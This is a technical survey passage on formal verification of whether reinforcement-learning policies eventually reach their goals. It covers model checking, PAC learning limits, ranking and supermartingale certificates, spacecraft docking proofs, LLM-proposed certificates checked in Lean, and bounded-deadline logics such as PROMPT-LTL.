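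Interval iteration can also be slow. On the example with the answer 0.75, it took about 300,000 rounds. Quatmann and Katoen speed it up by bounding the chance that undecided runs will arrive. In the example of the door that may lock, a step that settles the outcome is equally likely to mean arrival or failure. Since all undecided runs are in the same situation, their chance of arriving must be ½, and the method finds the exact answer after one round. Interval iteration would need about 66 million rounds to get within a millionth of it. On practical benchmarks, the average speed-up was about 20 per cent.

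Even a correct algorithm can be implemented incorrectly. In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) cite a related method whose published pseudocode had an omission that affected only one of 78 benchmark models. They used the proof assistant Isabelle to verify interval iteration from the mathematics down to the low-level code, including each calculation's rounding direction. The verified program ran at a speed competitive with existing tools.

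### Checking a trained policy

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, apply this approach to neural policies. Starting from the initial state, their tool gets the probability of each action from the network and multiplies it by the environment's transition probabilities. It repeats this for every state the policy can reach. For instance, if the policy chooses "up" with probability 0.3 and "up" leads to a certain state with probability 0.2, this adds 0.06 to the probability of moving to that state. The model checker Storm then analyses the resulting Markov chain.

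The network's size hardly matters, because the tool only queries the network and never encodes its neurons as constraints, but the number of states does. In one test case, the game Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. The Markov chain had 496 states, and the tool took 11 seconds to find that the chicken eventually crosses with probability 0.7. When Gross and Spieker left the moves open instead of using the trained policy, the probability was 1, so a better policy could always get the chicken across with that probability. For a game with 40,960 reachable states, building and checking the model took about 22 minutes.

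The result for Freeway has no step limit, unlike the unrolling results for neural policies, but it applies only if the policy has no memory and both states and actions are discrete. Continuous models usually need other methods, such as the supermartingale conditions that Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*.

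Some environments combine chance with free choice. For example, a door may jam at random while a caretaker decides when to unlock it. The model checker can then compute the lowest probability of reaching the goal over everything the caretaker might do.

### What samples can show

Often the transition probabilities are unknown, and the only option is to run the policy and count how often it reaches the goal. In Freeway, each crossing earns one point and ends the episode, so the average reward estimates the probability of crossing. Gross and Spieker report an average of 0.78 over 100 training episodes, compared with the computed probability of 0.7. Random variation could account for much of this difference, and the policy was still changing during training.

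Samples can support a claim that a policy often reaches its goal. One example is the policy that arrived in 90 of 100 episodes with a limit of 500 steps. If the episodes are independent and start as they will in use, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives 95 per cent confidence that the policy arrives within 500 steps with a probability of at least about 0.78. The probability of F goal is at least as high, because it also includes later arrivals.

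But no number of time-outs gives an upper limit below 1 for the probability of F goal. Suppose a robot waits at a door for 100,000 steps and the door stays shut. If the chance of opening is zero at every step, the robot never arrives. If it is one in a million, the robot arrives with probability 1. Yet in the second case the door still stays shut for all 100,000 steps with probability

(1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

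The two doors look exactly alike about 90 per cent of the time. An observer who knew that the chance was either zero or at least one in a million per step could tell them apart with 99 per cent reliability after about 4.6 million steps. Without that knowledge, the chance could always be above zero but so small that the observations would probably have missed it, however many steps they covered.

A deadline removes most of the difficulty. The probability of F[0,1000] goal is 0 with the first door and about 0.001 with the second, so confusing the two hardly changes the answer. Without the deadline, the probability of F goal is 0 with the first door and 1 with the second.

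### What a learner has to know

The same problem limits what an algorithm can learn about an unknown environment. Learning theorists ask for a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. After a known number of samples, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy whose success probability is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

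Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula has an efficient guarantee of this kind in every environment if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether the formula holds. F[0,k] goal therefore has such a guarantee, but F goal and G safe do not.

Their argument for F goal works like this. A robot stands in front of two levers. At each pull, one lever opens the way to the goal with probability p, and the other opens a trapdoor with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. The robot doesn't know which lever is which, and until something happens it can only guess. To choose correctly with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs at least

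log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

pulls. For δ = 0.1, this is 16 pulls if p is 0.1, about 1,600 if p is 0.001, and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of pulls is enough for every environment. With a deadline of k steps, a wrong guess costs little when p is small, because even the right lever reaches the goal with a probability of at most kp.

In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently proved that no algorithm has a PAC guarantee for all safety requirements, and noted that the proof also works for reaching a goal. They relate this to a lack of robustness. In one of their examples, changing two transition probabilities from 1 to 1 − δ changes which policy is best, however small δ is, and the new best policy succeeds with probability 0 in the original model. A policy that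 is best in a model estimated from data can therefore have no chance of success in the real environment, even if the model is almost exactly right.

These are worst-case results, so they don't show that a learner will do badly in a particular environment. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that existing algorithms often work well in practice, and suggest that realistic environments may have extra structure that makes learning possible.

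Later work makes such extra knowledge explicit. In *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) obtain a PAC guarantee by adding one parameter, the ε-recurrence time. For a Markov chain, this is the smallest number of steps T within which, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run enters a group of states that it can never leave and visits each of them at least twice. The first T steps of a run therefore usually show what it will do for ever.

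In the corridor whose door lets the robot through with probability 0.1, the robot needs three steps to reach the door and, in 99 per cent of runs, at most 44 attempts to get through it. The recurrence time for ε = 0.01 is therefore about 50 steps. A user who doesn't know the recurrence time can use the upper bound from Perez and colleagues, which is based on the number of states and the smallest positive transition probability. For this corridor, with five states and a smallest probability of 0.1, the bound is about 5.3 million steps, because it has to cover the worst chain with those two values, in which the robot might need five unlikely moves in a row.

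A programmer can often look up the smallest probability in a simulator's code, but for a real building its value must be assumed, as fairness is, and observation alone cannot confirm it.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) does not require the smallest transition probability to be known, but it gives a weaker guarantee. Its algorithm guesses this probability and, at every stage, halves the guess, the permitted error and the permitted failure probability. Once the guess is low enough, each stage has a PAC guarantee. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and from some stage on every policy the algorithm returns is optimal.

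Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, prove that a simpler algorithm, which never estimates the transition probabilities, also converges to the best policy in the limit. The proof applies to MDPs in which every policy reaches a terminal state with probability 1. For 10,000 states and four actions, the algorithm stores about 40,000 values, while a method that estimates every transition may need 400 million.

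Both guarantees concern what happens eventually, with no deadline. Palasamudram and colleagues' algorithm returns only optimal policies from some stage onward, but that stage depends on the unknown probabilities, so a user who stops the algorithm after any stage cannot tell whether it has reached that point.

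## Can arrival be proved without following every run to its end?

We can prove that policy A reaches cell 4 of the corridor, and we don't have to unroll its run to do so. The robot starts at most four cells from the goal, each step outside the goal brings it one cell closer, and the distance cannot fall below zero, so the robot must arrive. This argument is about single steps, so checking it for a neural policy doesn't require a copy of the network for every step of the run.

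### Quantities that cannot fall for ever

Computer scientists call a quantity like this distance a ranking function. It gives each state s a value V(s) from a set with no infinite decreasing sequence, such as the non-negative integers, and every step from a state outside the goal must lower that value. In a non-deterministic environment, every possible next state must have a lower value than the current one.

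Policy B has no ranking function. It moves from cell 2 to cell 3 and back, so a ranking function V would need V(3) to be lower than V(2) and V(2) to be lower than V(3). Any reachable loop outside the goal rules out a ranking function in the same way.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) divides such proofs into a proof rule and a certificate. The proof rule is a general theorem that a system meets the requirement if a function with certain properties exists. The certificate is a function with those properties for one particular system. Mathematicians have to prove the rule only once, so most of the work is finding certificates.

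If V takes real values, we require it to have a lower bound and to fall by at least some fixed amount ε > 0 at every step outside the goal. Just falling at every step isn't enough, since the robot that halves its distance to its target always gets closer but never reaches it. If that robot starts one metre away and only has to come within a millimetre, each step outside the goal shortens the distance by at least half a millimetre. It can take at most 2,000 such steps, so it arrives.

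Control engineers use a related tool, the Lyapunov function, which Abate compares to stored energy. It is lowest at one resting point and falls along every run nearby, which proves that the system converges to that point. Convergence is weaker than arrival, since the robot that keeps halving its distance to the target converges to it without reaching it. If the goal is a region around the resting point, every run that converges eventually enters that region, but the basic Lyapunov conditions don't limit how long this takes.

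### Arriving without entering an unsafe state

A robot usually has to avoid something on its way. Mandal and colleagues use a certificate that covers both arrival and avoidance in a deterministic closed loop. It needs four numbers, with α > β ≥ γ and ε > 0, and a function V that meets these conditions:

- V is at least γ in every state.
- V is at most β in every initial state.
- V is at least α in every unsafe state.
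- From every state outside the goal where V is at most β, the next step lowers V by at least ε.

A run starts with V at or below β, and the last condition keeps V at or below β until the run reaches the goal. V is above β in every unsafe state, so the run cannot enter one before it reaches the goal.

The conditions also limit how long the run can take. If it is outside the goal for its first n states, V has fallen n times and is now at most β − nε. Since V cannot be lower than γ,

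n ≤ (β − γ)/ε

Mandal and colleagues state only that the run eventually reaches the goal, but their conditions always imply a deadline too. If β is 1, γ is 0 and ε is 0.01, the run can pass through at most 100 states outside the goal, so it arrives by step 100. The certificate therefore proves F[0,100] goal as well as F goal.

The deadline depends on the choice of V. For the robot that halves its distance d, using d itself gives a deadline of 2,000 steps. The logarithm log₂ d is a better choice because it falls by exactly 1 at each step. We can give it a lower bound by counting any distance below half a millimetre as half a millimetre. V then starts at 0 and never goes below about −10.97, so the deadline is step 10, which is when the robot actually arrives.

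The four conditions prove "¬unsafe U goal", meaning that the run reaches the goal and avoids unsafe states until then. None of them applies to a step that starts in the goal, so a robot could satisfy all four, pass through its target and then drive into a wall. Ruling out later accidents requires either that the run end at the goal or that V meet further conditions there.

### Train, check and retrain

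For a simple robot, a person can guess a suitable V. For a neural policy this is usually impossible, so researchers train a second network to serve as V. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* describes a loop with three steps:

1. Train V on sampled states until all of them satisfy the conditions.
2. Use an exact solver to search all states for one that violates a condition.
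3. If the solver finds one, add states close to it to the training data and go back to step 1. If there is none, the proof is complete.

The guarantee comes from the solver's last search, so it doesn't depend on how V was found. Training proves nothing because it covers only samples.

That search needs one copy of the policy and two copies of V, one for the current state and one for the next. In the spacecraft study described below, the policy had two layers of 20 neurons and V had two layers of 30, so the search involved 40 + 2 × 60 = 160 ReLUs from the networks, regardless of the flight's length. Unrolling 50 steps would have required 2,000 ReLUs for the policy alone.

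In that study, the loop trained the policy together with V. If the solver found a state from which V did not fall, training could change V or what the policy does there. This makes sense for someone who wants to build a controller with a proof. But the proof applies to the policy that comes out of the loop, which may behave differently from the one that went in, so its developers have to test its performance again. To verify a policy already in use, they would have to keep it fixed and train only V.

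### Docking a spacecraft

In 2024, Mandal and colleagues tried to prove that a simulated spacecraft docks with another, using k-induction as well as the grid of cells described earlier. The spacecraft counts as docked once it enters a 0.7-metre square around the other craft.

The proof requires that, whatever state the craft starts from, either its distance to the target or its speed has fallen by more than ε after k steps. Distance is measured as the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances, which keeps the constraints linear. Requiring the distance alone to fall would be too strict, because a craft that is drifting away gets farther from its target before its thrusters can turn it round.

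The original policy had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Verifying it was slow, and in many regions the solver found counterexamples for every k tested. In one counterexample, the craft started almost at rest less than a metre from its target, moved steadily away, and turned round only after many steps.

Mandal and colleagues then redesigned the policy to make it easier to verify. They cut each layer to 20 neurons and switched to ReLUs. In training, the craft now started at most 5 metres from its target instead of 150, and the reward depended on the same distance measure as the property. The new policy flew almost straight to the target.

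This time the proof succeeded for positions up to 25 metres away along each axis and velocities up to 0.2 metres per second in each direction, which were divided into 71 regions. The necessary k ranged from 1 to 12, with a median of 3. Half of the regions took less than two seconds, while the slowest took about 72 minutes. Regions close to the target were the hardest.

But the property doesn't establish that the craft docks, as Mandal and colleagues themselves state. It shows only that the craft moves towards its target at some point, because its speed cannot keep falling for ever. A craft that swings back and forth like a pendulum would also satisfy it:

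| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to target | 5 m | 4 m | 5 m | 4 m | and so on |
| Speed | low | high | low | high | and so on |

A craft may never dock even if either its distance or its speed falls at every step, because one can rise while the other falls. A ranking function rules this out because it is a single quantity that must fall at every step.

Mandal and colleagues proposed a second property and left its proof to future work. It requires that if the next step brings the craft closer, the distance will have fallen by more than ε after some number of steps. Proving their formula for this property would still not show that a craft arrives, because the swinging craft satisfies it too. From 5 metres, the next step brings the craft a full metre closer, and from 4 metres, the next step takes it farther away, so the formula requires nothing there.

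### What the certificates proved

The same team did prove docking in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*. The craft also had to obey a speed limit that tightened as it approached its target. Simulations had suggested that the speed limit would be harder to meet. A policy with two layers of 16 neurons docked in all of 4,000 trials but kept to the limit in only 30 per cent. A policy with two layers of four neurons always kept to the limit but docked only 10 per cent of the time.

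The researchers compared three ways of building certificates. The plain version trains V on all the conditions. The filtered version fixes V at −10 in the goal and 1.2 in unsafe states, so the network has to learn V only for the remaining states. The third version links several filtered certificates in a chain. Its first policy takes the craft from a small area to the target. Each later policy starts from a larger area and only has to bring the craft into the region covered by the previous certificate.

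Each entry below shows how many of five attempts, each limited to 12 hours, produced a complete proof. For chains, the entry refers to the last link.

| Starting area, from the target along each axis | Plain | Filtered | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 2 m | 0 | 5 | – |
| up to 3 m | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| up to 4 m | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| up to 5 m | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| up to 11 m | – | – | 5 |

The plain version succeeded only once, for starts within 1 metre. The largest chain had five links and took about 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest of the five attempts at each link. The resulting proof is about five policies and a rule for switching between them. It covers starts within 11 metres along each axis, while the original task had starts up to 150 metres away.

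The proof comes with a very long deadline. The researchers set β to 1 and ε to 10⁻⁷. They don't report the lowest value of V, but if it is the −10 assigned to the goal, each link has a deadline of

(1 + 10)/10⁻⁷ = 110 million steps

In the simulations, policies of about this size docked after 50 to 60 steps on average. The proven deadline is much longer, partly because of the choice of ε. Training required V to fall by at least 10⁻⁴ on the sampled states, a thousand times the decrease the solver checked. If V fell by that much everywhere, the deadline would be 110,000 steps, but the solver didn't verify this.

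### Certificates for random systems

If the environment is random, V may rise on some steps as long as it falls on average. For the door that lets a robot through with probability 0.1 at each attempt, V can be 10 at the door and 0 behind it. The expected value of V after the next attempt is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, a fall of 1. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. It is a ranking supermartingale if its expected value also falls by at least a fixed ε at each step outside the goal.

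If a ranking supermartingale is never negative, the system reaches the goal with probability 1, after at most V/ε steps on average. For the door, that bound is ten steps, although a single run may take longer.

Often we want to prove that a robot reaches its goal without an accident with at least some probability p. In their 2025 comparison, Cao and colleagues examine several conditions for this. One of them, from 2023, requires that:

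- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every initial state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- From every state outside the goal where V is at most 1/(1 − p), its expected next value is lower by at least ε.

For p = 0.9, V must be at least 10 in unsafe states. V starts at 1 or less, never becomes negative and doesn't rise on average, so it can reach 10 in at most a tenth of runs. In the other runs, V cannot keep falling forever, so they reach the goal with probability 1.

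Suppose each attempt at the door also carries a 0.01 chance of slipping into a stairwell. Set V to 1 at the door, 0 behind it and 10.5 in the stairwell. The expected value after the next attempt is

0.89 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.01 × 10.5 = 0.995

This is 0.005 less than 1, so the robot gets through safely with probability at least 0.9. The exact probability is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909.

Some conditions are much more restrictive. An older one can prove a positive probability of arrival only if the system has some chance of staying in the safe area forever, even after reaching the goal. Cao and colleagues consider a robot in a bounded area with normally distributed disturbances. The robot will eventually leave the area with probability 1, so the condition proves nothing, even if the robot nearly always reaches its goal first.

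The 2023 condition assumes a known region that the system can never leave, whatever the disturbances, and such a region may not exist. All the conditions in the comparison are valid ways to prove that the system reaches its goal, but in general any of them may fail even when that claim is true.

Supermartingales can also prove more than a single arrival. Abate lists results for recurrence (GF), persistence (FG), and a class of requirements that includes all of LTL.

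### Neural model checking

Ranking functions can also handle all of LTL in systems without randomness. In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) combine a system with the Büchi automaton for the negated requirement. On any run that violates the requirement, this automaton must pass through accepting states infinitely often. They train a small network V that never rises along a run and that falls whenever the automaton leaves an accepting state. V can fall only finitely many times, so no run can violate the requirement.

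Suppose a patrol robot walks back and forth between cell 0 and cell 4 forever, and the requirement is GF (cell 4). A run violates this requirement if the robot stays away from cell 4 from some step on. While the automaton follows such a run, V can be the number of steps until the next visit to cell 4. When the robot has just left cell 4 and entered cell 3, V is 7, and it falls by 1 with each step. When the robot reaches cell 4 again, the automaton can no longer follow the run, so it doesn't matter that the count restarts.

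Giacobbe and colleagues applied this to computer circuits instead of learned policies. They trained networks with two hidden layers, of eight and five neurons, on random runs, usually for less than five minutes. A solver then checked the conditions for all transitions. The method solved 180 of 194 tasks from ten circuit designs, with five hours allowed for each task. A leading commercial tool solved 156, and the academic tools nuXmv and ABC solved 117 and 57.

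The method could not restrict V to reachable states, so it would fail on policy D. This policy never enters cell 0 but would stay there forever if it did, and no ranking function can decrease on a step from cell 0 to itself. As with k-induction, an inductive invariant that excludes cell 0 solves the problem.

*Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, by Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, obtains both the invariant and the ranking function from one network. The ranking conditions must hold only where V is at most a chosen threshold κ. For policy D, V could be 3, 2, 1 and 0 in cells 1 to 4 and 100 in cell 0, with κ = 3. The run starts at or below κ and V never rises there, so the states at or below κ form an invariant. The number β plays the same role as κ in the spacecraft certificates.

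The newer method trains V with a constraint solver instead of gradient descent. The researchers tested it on 634 tasks, again with a limit of five hours each:

| Tasks solved | Safety (206) | Liveness (219) | Safety and liveness combined (209) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer method | 190 | 192 | 172 |
| 2024 method | – | 172 | – |
| nuXmv | 206 | 180 | 154 |
| rIC3 | 196 | 110 | 129 |
| ABC | 206 | 78 | 96 |

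It did best where a proof needs a ranking function. On pure safety tasks, it fell slightly behind the older tools, which have had decades of development for such tasks. These designs are all standard textbook circuits. If part of the system were a neural policy, each check would also have to include that network.

### Certificates written by language models

A language model can also propose V as a formula instead of a network. In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol writes a certificate and, if the task needs one, a formula for the controller. The system first tests the proposal on sampled states. It then sends each condition to conventional solvers or to Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program checks every step of a proof. If a condition fails, the model receives the counterexample or error message and tries again, up to five times.

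The model may write the certificate and the Lean proof, but it cannot change the statement to be proved. The system also rejects proofs that contain placeholders or extra axioms. As a result, a mistake by the model can waste time but cannot lead to a false proof.

In one example, the system's speed depended on a cosine and its state could be anywhere in the plane. Solvers proved three of the four conditions, but the only solver that could handle the remaining condition timed out after 30 seconds. Lean rejected the model's first two proofs of that condition, one because it used a lemma name that does not exist, and accepted the third.

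On a collection of 105 systems, the method found and proved certificates for 81:

| Version | Systems verified, of 105 |
|---|---|
| Solvers and Lean, with feedback | 81 |
| Solvers and Lean, first proposal only | 63 |
| Lean only, with feedback | 60 |
| Solvers only, with feedback | 57 |

Cao and colleagues also ran five earlier methods on the 51 systems that at least one of those methods supports. Together, the five methods verified 19 systems by their own standards, which may leave out a small area around the resting point or allow a numerical tolerance. Only 11 of the 19 certificates met the exact conditions. LLM2Cert verified 40 of the 51 systems under the exact conditions.

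The tasks concern stability, convergence and safety, and none requires arrival by a certain step. The controllers are short formulas, so the results don't show how well a language model would do with a trained network, whose behaviour is much harder to summarise in a formula. The language model tested is no longer among the strongest available, and a newer one would probably find more certificates.

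### What a failed search shows

If a search for a certificate fails, we learn nothing about whether the policy arrives. The policy may be faulty, but it's also possible that the network for V was too small, the training got stuck or the solver ran out of time. The studies above contain many such failures on systems that do meet their requirements:

- The 2024 method of Giacobbe and colleagues solved none of the ten tasks for one circuit, a display controller, because training got stuck. The commercial tool proved all ten. When the researchers ran the 2024 method again for the later paper, it solved nine of them.
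- For another circuit, the newer method of Giacobbe and colleagues solved none of 16 liveness tasks, while the 2024 method solved 15.
- In the 2025 comparison by Cao and colleagues, neural certificates failed on two examples for which polynomials worked. In a third example, a network with two layers of four neurons failed to prove a probability of 0.8, but one with two layers of eight succeeded in 31 seconds.
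- For spacecraft starting up to 4 metres away, single certificates failed in every attempt and chains succeeded in every attempt, although the chains could also use different policies.

A counterexample from the solver is no more conclusive, because it refutes only the current V. V doesn't fall enough from that state, but a different V might. The developer can still use the counterexample to look for a real failure, by running the policy from that state to see whether it enters a loop and checking whether any initial state leads to that state.

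Even an ideal search can fail if the certificate is too complicated for the network to represent. Suppose every run of a policy arrives within N steps. Then a certificate always exists. For each state, let V be the largest number of steps that any run from that state still needs, capped at N + 1. Along every run, V starts at N or less and falls by at least 1 at each step until the run reaches the goal. But V can differ greatly between nearby states. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, moving its starting point by a centimetre may change the route and add 50 steps. A network with a few dozen neurons may be unable to represent all these jumps, and there may be no simpler certificate.

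These four conditions always imply a common deadline, so if there is no common deadline, no certificate can satisfy them. The distance to the target is a valid ranking function for the robot that can start at any distance and moves one metre closer at each step, but no number β is large enough for every starting point.

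## What is lost when "eventually" becomes "within k steps"?

The robot that can start at any distance from its target always arrives, but no single number of steps is enough for every start. It therefore satisfies F goal but violates F[0,k] goal for every k. A check that replaces "eventually" with "within k steps" would reject this correct policy for every choice of k. This cannot happen if the closed loop has a common deadline, a single step by which every run has arrived.

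### When every run arrives by the same step

If F goal is true in a finite closed loop with N non-goal states, every run reaches the goal by step N, so all runs share a deadline. As we saw earlier, a run still outside the goal at step N must have repeated a state, which gives a lasso that could loop forever without reaching the goal.

A fairness assumption can remove the common deadline even in a model as small as the corridor with a door. Under GF open, policy A always arrives, but the door may stay shut for any finite number of steps first. The argument for a common deadline fails here because the assumption excludes the lasso on which the door stays shut forever.

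If the state consists of real numbers and the environment is deterministic, three conditions together guarantee a common deadline whenever F goal is true:

- The next state depends continuously on the current one.
- The set of initial states is compact, which here means that it is bounded and includes its boundary.
- The goal is open, so every goal state has a small neighbourhood that also lies in the goal.

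To see why, let Uₙ be the set of starts from which the robot is in the goal at step n. A sequence of n continuous steps is continuous, so if one start leads into the open goal at step n, all starts close enough to it do too, which makes Uₙ open. Every start arrives at some step, so the sets U₀, U₁, U₂, … cover all the starts. Because the set of starts is compact, finitely many of these open sets cover it, and the largest n among them is a common deadline.

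The argument also works with wind if the wind's strength lies in a closed, bounded range and the next state depends continuously on it, because infinite sequences of wind strengths then also form a compact set.

A proof that a policy eventually reaches its goal need not give a value for k. *Symplectic Inductive Bias for Data-Driven Target Reachability in Hamiltonian Systems* (2026) studies systems such as a frictionless pendulum. It first proves that the controller eventually reaches its target, but to derive a time limit it has to assume upper bounds on how long the uncontrolled motion takes at two stages.

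### A policy with no common deadline

Many policies score a few possible actions and choose the one with the highest score. The scores may change continuously with the state, but the chosen action jumps from one to another, so the closed loop may not be continuous.

Suppose a policy has to tip over a pole that stands on its end. Let x, between 0 and 1, measure how far the pole leans, and let the goal be x > ½. If the pole already leans, the policy waits, and x doubles at each step. If the pole is exactly upright, the policy pushes it and x jumps to 1:

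x′ = 2x if 0 < x ≤ ½,  x′ = 1 if x = 0

Once the pole is in the goal, it stays there.

| Starting value of x | 0 | ½ | ¼ | 1/1024 | 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to reach the goal | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 1074 |

Every start reaches the goal, but a start at x = 2⁻ⁿ takes n steps, so no single k is large enough for all starts. The jump at x = 0 allows every start to reach the goal without a shared bound. If the closed loop were continuous, x′ would have to be 0 at x = 0, because 2x approaches 0 there. A pole that starts upright would then never fall, and F goal would be false.

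There may also be no single k that works for every start if the goal is not open. Suppose x doubles at each step until it reaches 1, and the goal consists of the two values 0 and 1. This closed loop is continuous and every start reaches the goal, but a start at 2⁻ⁿ takes n steps.

In double precision, the smallest positive number is 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴ and doubling causes no rounding error. The worst start takes 1074 steps, so a common deadline exists after all. That deadline comes from the number format rather than the pole, since single precision would give 149. Testing is unlikely to reveal either figure, because when x is drawn at random from the whole range, only about one start in two million takes more than 20 steps.

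### Choosing k

The main practical argument for a deadline is that F[0,k] goal is a safety property, so a finite run can refute it and a k-step unrolling can settle it. A deadline also lets a learner work with a known number of samples. Few people who ask for a robot to arrive "eventually" would accept a ten-year wait. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, in *From Liveness to Promptness*, observed that designers tend to read F as bounded by some unknown k, and that they often don't accept a proof of F without some limit on the wait.

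A deadline can be a means of proof or a requirement. Someone who only wants to prove F goal can try any k, and a failed check doesn't settle whether F goal holds. When the deadline is a requirement, for example because the battery lasts 500 steps, a failed check means the policy violates it.

Choosing k is difficult in both cases. If k is too small, the check rejects good policies, as it does policy A in the corridor when k = 3. If k is too large, no solver can finish. The exact searches described earlier reached at most 20 steps. A certificate supplies a deadline without unrolling, but that deadline can be far too long to be useful, like the 110 million steps for the docking spacecraft.

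Kupferman and colleagues add that the right k may depend on a system that nobody has built yet, and may change whenever someone modifies the system. A large k can also make the automaton for the requirement very large.

The right k may also depend on where the system starts. If a robot can start between 5 and 500 metres from its target and covers one metre per step, a common deadline must be at least 500 steps. A robot that starts 5 metres away could then waste 495 steps and still pass. A fairer deadline would allow, say, two steps per metre of initial distance, plus ten. The modeller can add a countdown to the state, set it from the starting position, and check that it never runs out before the robot arrives, which is still a safety property. The same method would work for the pole, with a limit of log₂(1/x) steps, rounded up, for positive x and one step for x = 0.

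*Concurrent games and semi-random determinacy* (2018) objects to sharp time limits because it would be unusual to be happy with a wait of b time units but find b + 1 completely unacceptable. It suggests combining an acceptable response time with a limit on the number of missed deadlines. For example, a robot on call might be required to respond within 60 steps, with at most three exceptions.

### Requiring a bound without naming it

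Kupferman and colleagues proposed a logic, PROMPT-LTL, for designers who want some bound but don't know which. It adds an operator, Fₚ, called "prompt eventually". A system satisfies a formula containing Fₚ if there is a single k such that all its runs satisfy the formula when F[0,k] replaces every Fₚ. For reaching a goal on a single run, Fₚ is equivalent to ordinary "eventually", because a run that reaches the goal does so at some particular step.

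For the pole in real arithmetic, F goal is true and Fₚ goal is false. In a finite system without fairness assumptions, F goal and Fₚ goal agree, by the proof above. Similar reasoning gives a common bound for GF p and for the response formula G(r → F p). But FG p can hold without a common bound, as an example adapted from Kupferman and colleagues shows. A robot rests on its charger. A person may lift it off once, at any step, and at the next step it returns for good. Every run satisfies FG charger, but the person can wait any number of steps before lifting the robot, so no k bounds the time until it is on the charger to stay.

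To reason about Fₚ, Kupferman and colleagues add a proposition unrelated to the system and treat it as a colour, green when true and red when false. This divides each run into blocks of a single colour. They replace the prompt formula with an ordinary LTL formula that requires the colour to keep changing forever and each promised event to happen within two blocks. If no block is longer than k steps, each promised event happens within 2k steps.

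The LTL formula can force every block to end, but it cannot limit how long a block lasts. If a controller with n states also chooses the colours, its number of states sets that limit. A block of more than n + 1 steps would contain a repeated state, so the controller could stay in one colour for ever and violate the formula. Every promised event therefore happens within 2n + 2 steps. Checking an existing system takes some additional work, but the worst-case complexity is the same as for ordinary LTL.

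Alur and Henzinger, in *Finitary Fairness*, applied a similar idea to assumptions about the environment. GF open permits a door that stays shut for one step, then two, then three, and so on, opening briefly each time. Finitary fairness rules this out by requiring each run to have some k, which need not be known, such that the door never stays shut for more than k steps in a row. They argue that this is realistic for schedulers, the programs that decide which process a computer runs next. A scheduler that makes no random choices has finitely many states, so it cannot keep lengthening the waits forever.

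Whether a policy reaches its goal can depend on the stronger assumption. Suppose a robot at a door tries to go through at every step except steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, when it pauses to recalibrate its sensors. A door that opens only during these pauses satisfies GF open but never lets the robot through. Under finitary fairness the robot always gets through, because the gaps between its pauses eventually become longer than k. The example requires a robot that can count steps without limit. Alur and Henzinger proved that for finite-state programs, a temporal formula holds under finitary fairness exactly when it holds under ordinary fairness.

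Finitary fairness also simplifies proofs. One can add to the model a variable that holds the unknown k from the start and another, c, that counts how many more steps the door may stay shut. While policy A waits in cell 3, c falls at every step, so it can serve as a ranking function there.

Finitary fairness is still a liveness property, so it can't be refuted from a log: any finite sequence of openings and closings can continue with bounded gaps between openings. It also doesn't fit a door that opens at random. If the door opens with probability 0.1 at each step, GF open is true with probability 1, but the door will also, with probability 1, eventually stay shut for more than k steps, however large k is.

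Finitary fairness also doesn't give a common deadline, since each run may have a different k. Policy A reaches cell 3 at step 3. If the same k applies to all runs, it then waits at most k steps and reaches the goal by step k + 4. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) assumes this kind of bounded fairness for prompt requirements on concurrent processes, because a scheduler that can delay a process without limit generally makes promptness impossible.

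### When the episode sets the deadline

Sometimes nobody chooses k deliberately. An experimenter who scores episodes of H steps with LTLf, the finite-run version of LTL, is checking F[0,H] p when they write F p, so the episode length becomes the deadline.

Formulas about endless behaviour change more, since GF p and FG p both come to mean "p holds at the last step". De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, point out that the response formula G(r → F p) keeps a useful meaning, although a call just before the end of the episode leaves the robot almost no time to answer.

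Some requirements become impossible to satisfy. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, give a formula that a robot patrolling two offices, a and b, could satisfy for ever:

F a ∧ G(a → F b) ∧ G(b → F a) ∧ G ¬(a ∧ b)

The formula requires the robot to visit office a at least once, follow every visit to one office with a visit to the other, and never be in both at once. On a finite run, the last visit to an office has no visit to the other after it, so every finite run violates the formula. A learner rewarded only for satisfying the formula would never receive a reward.

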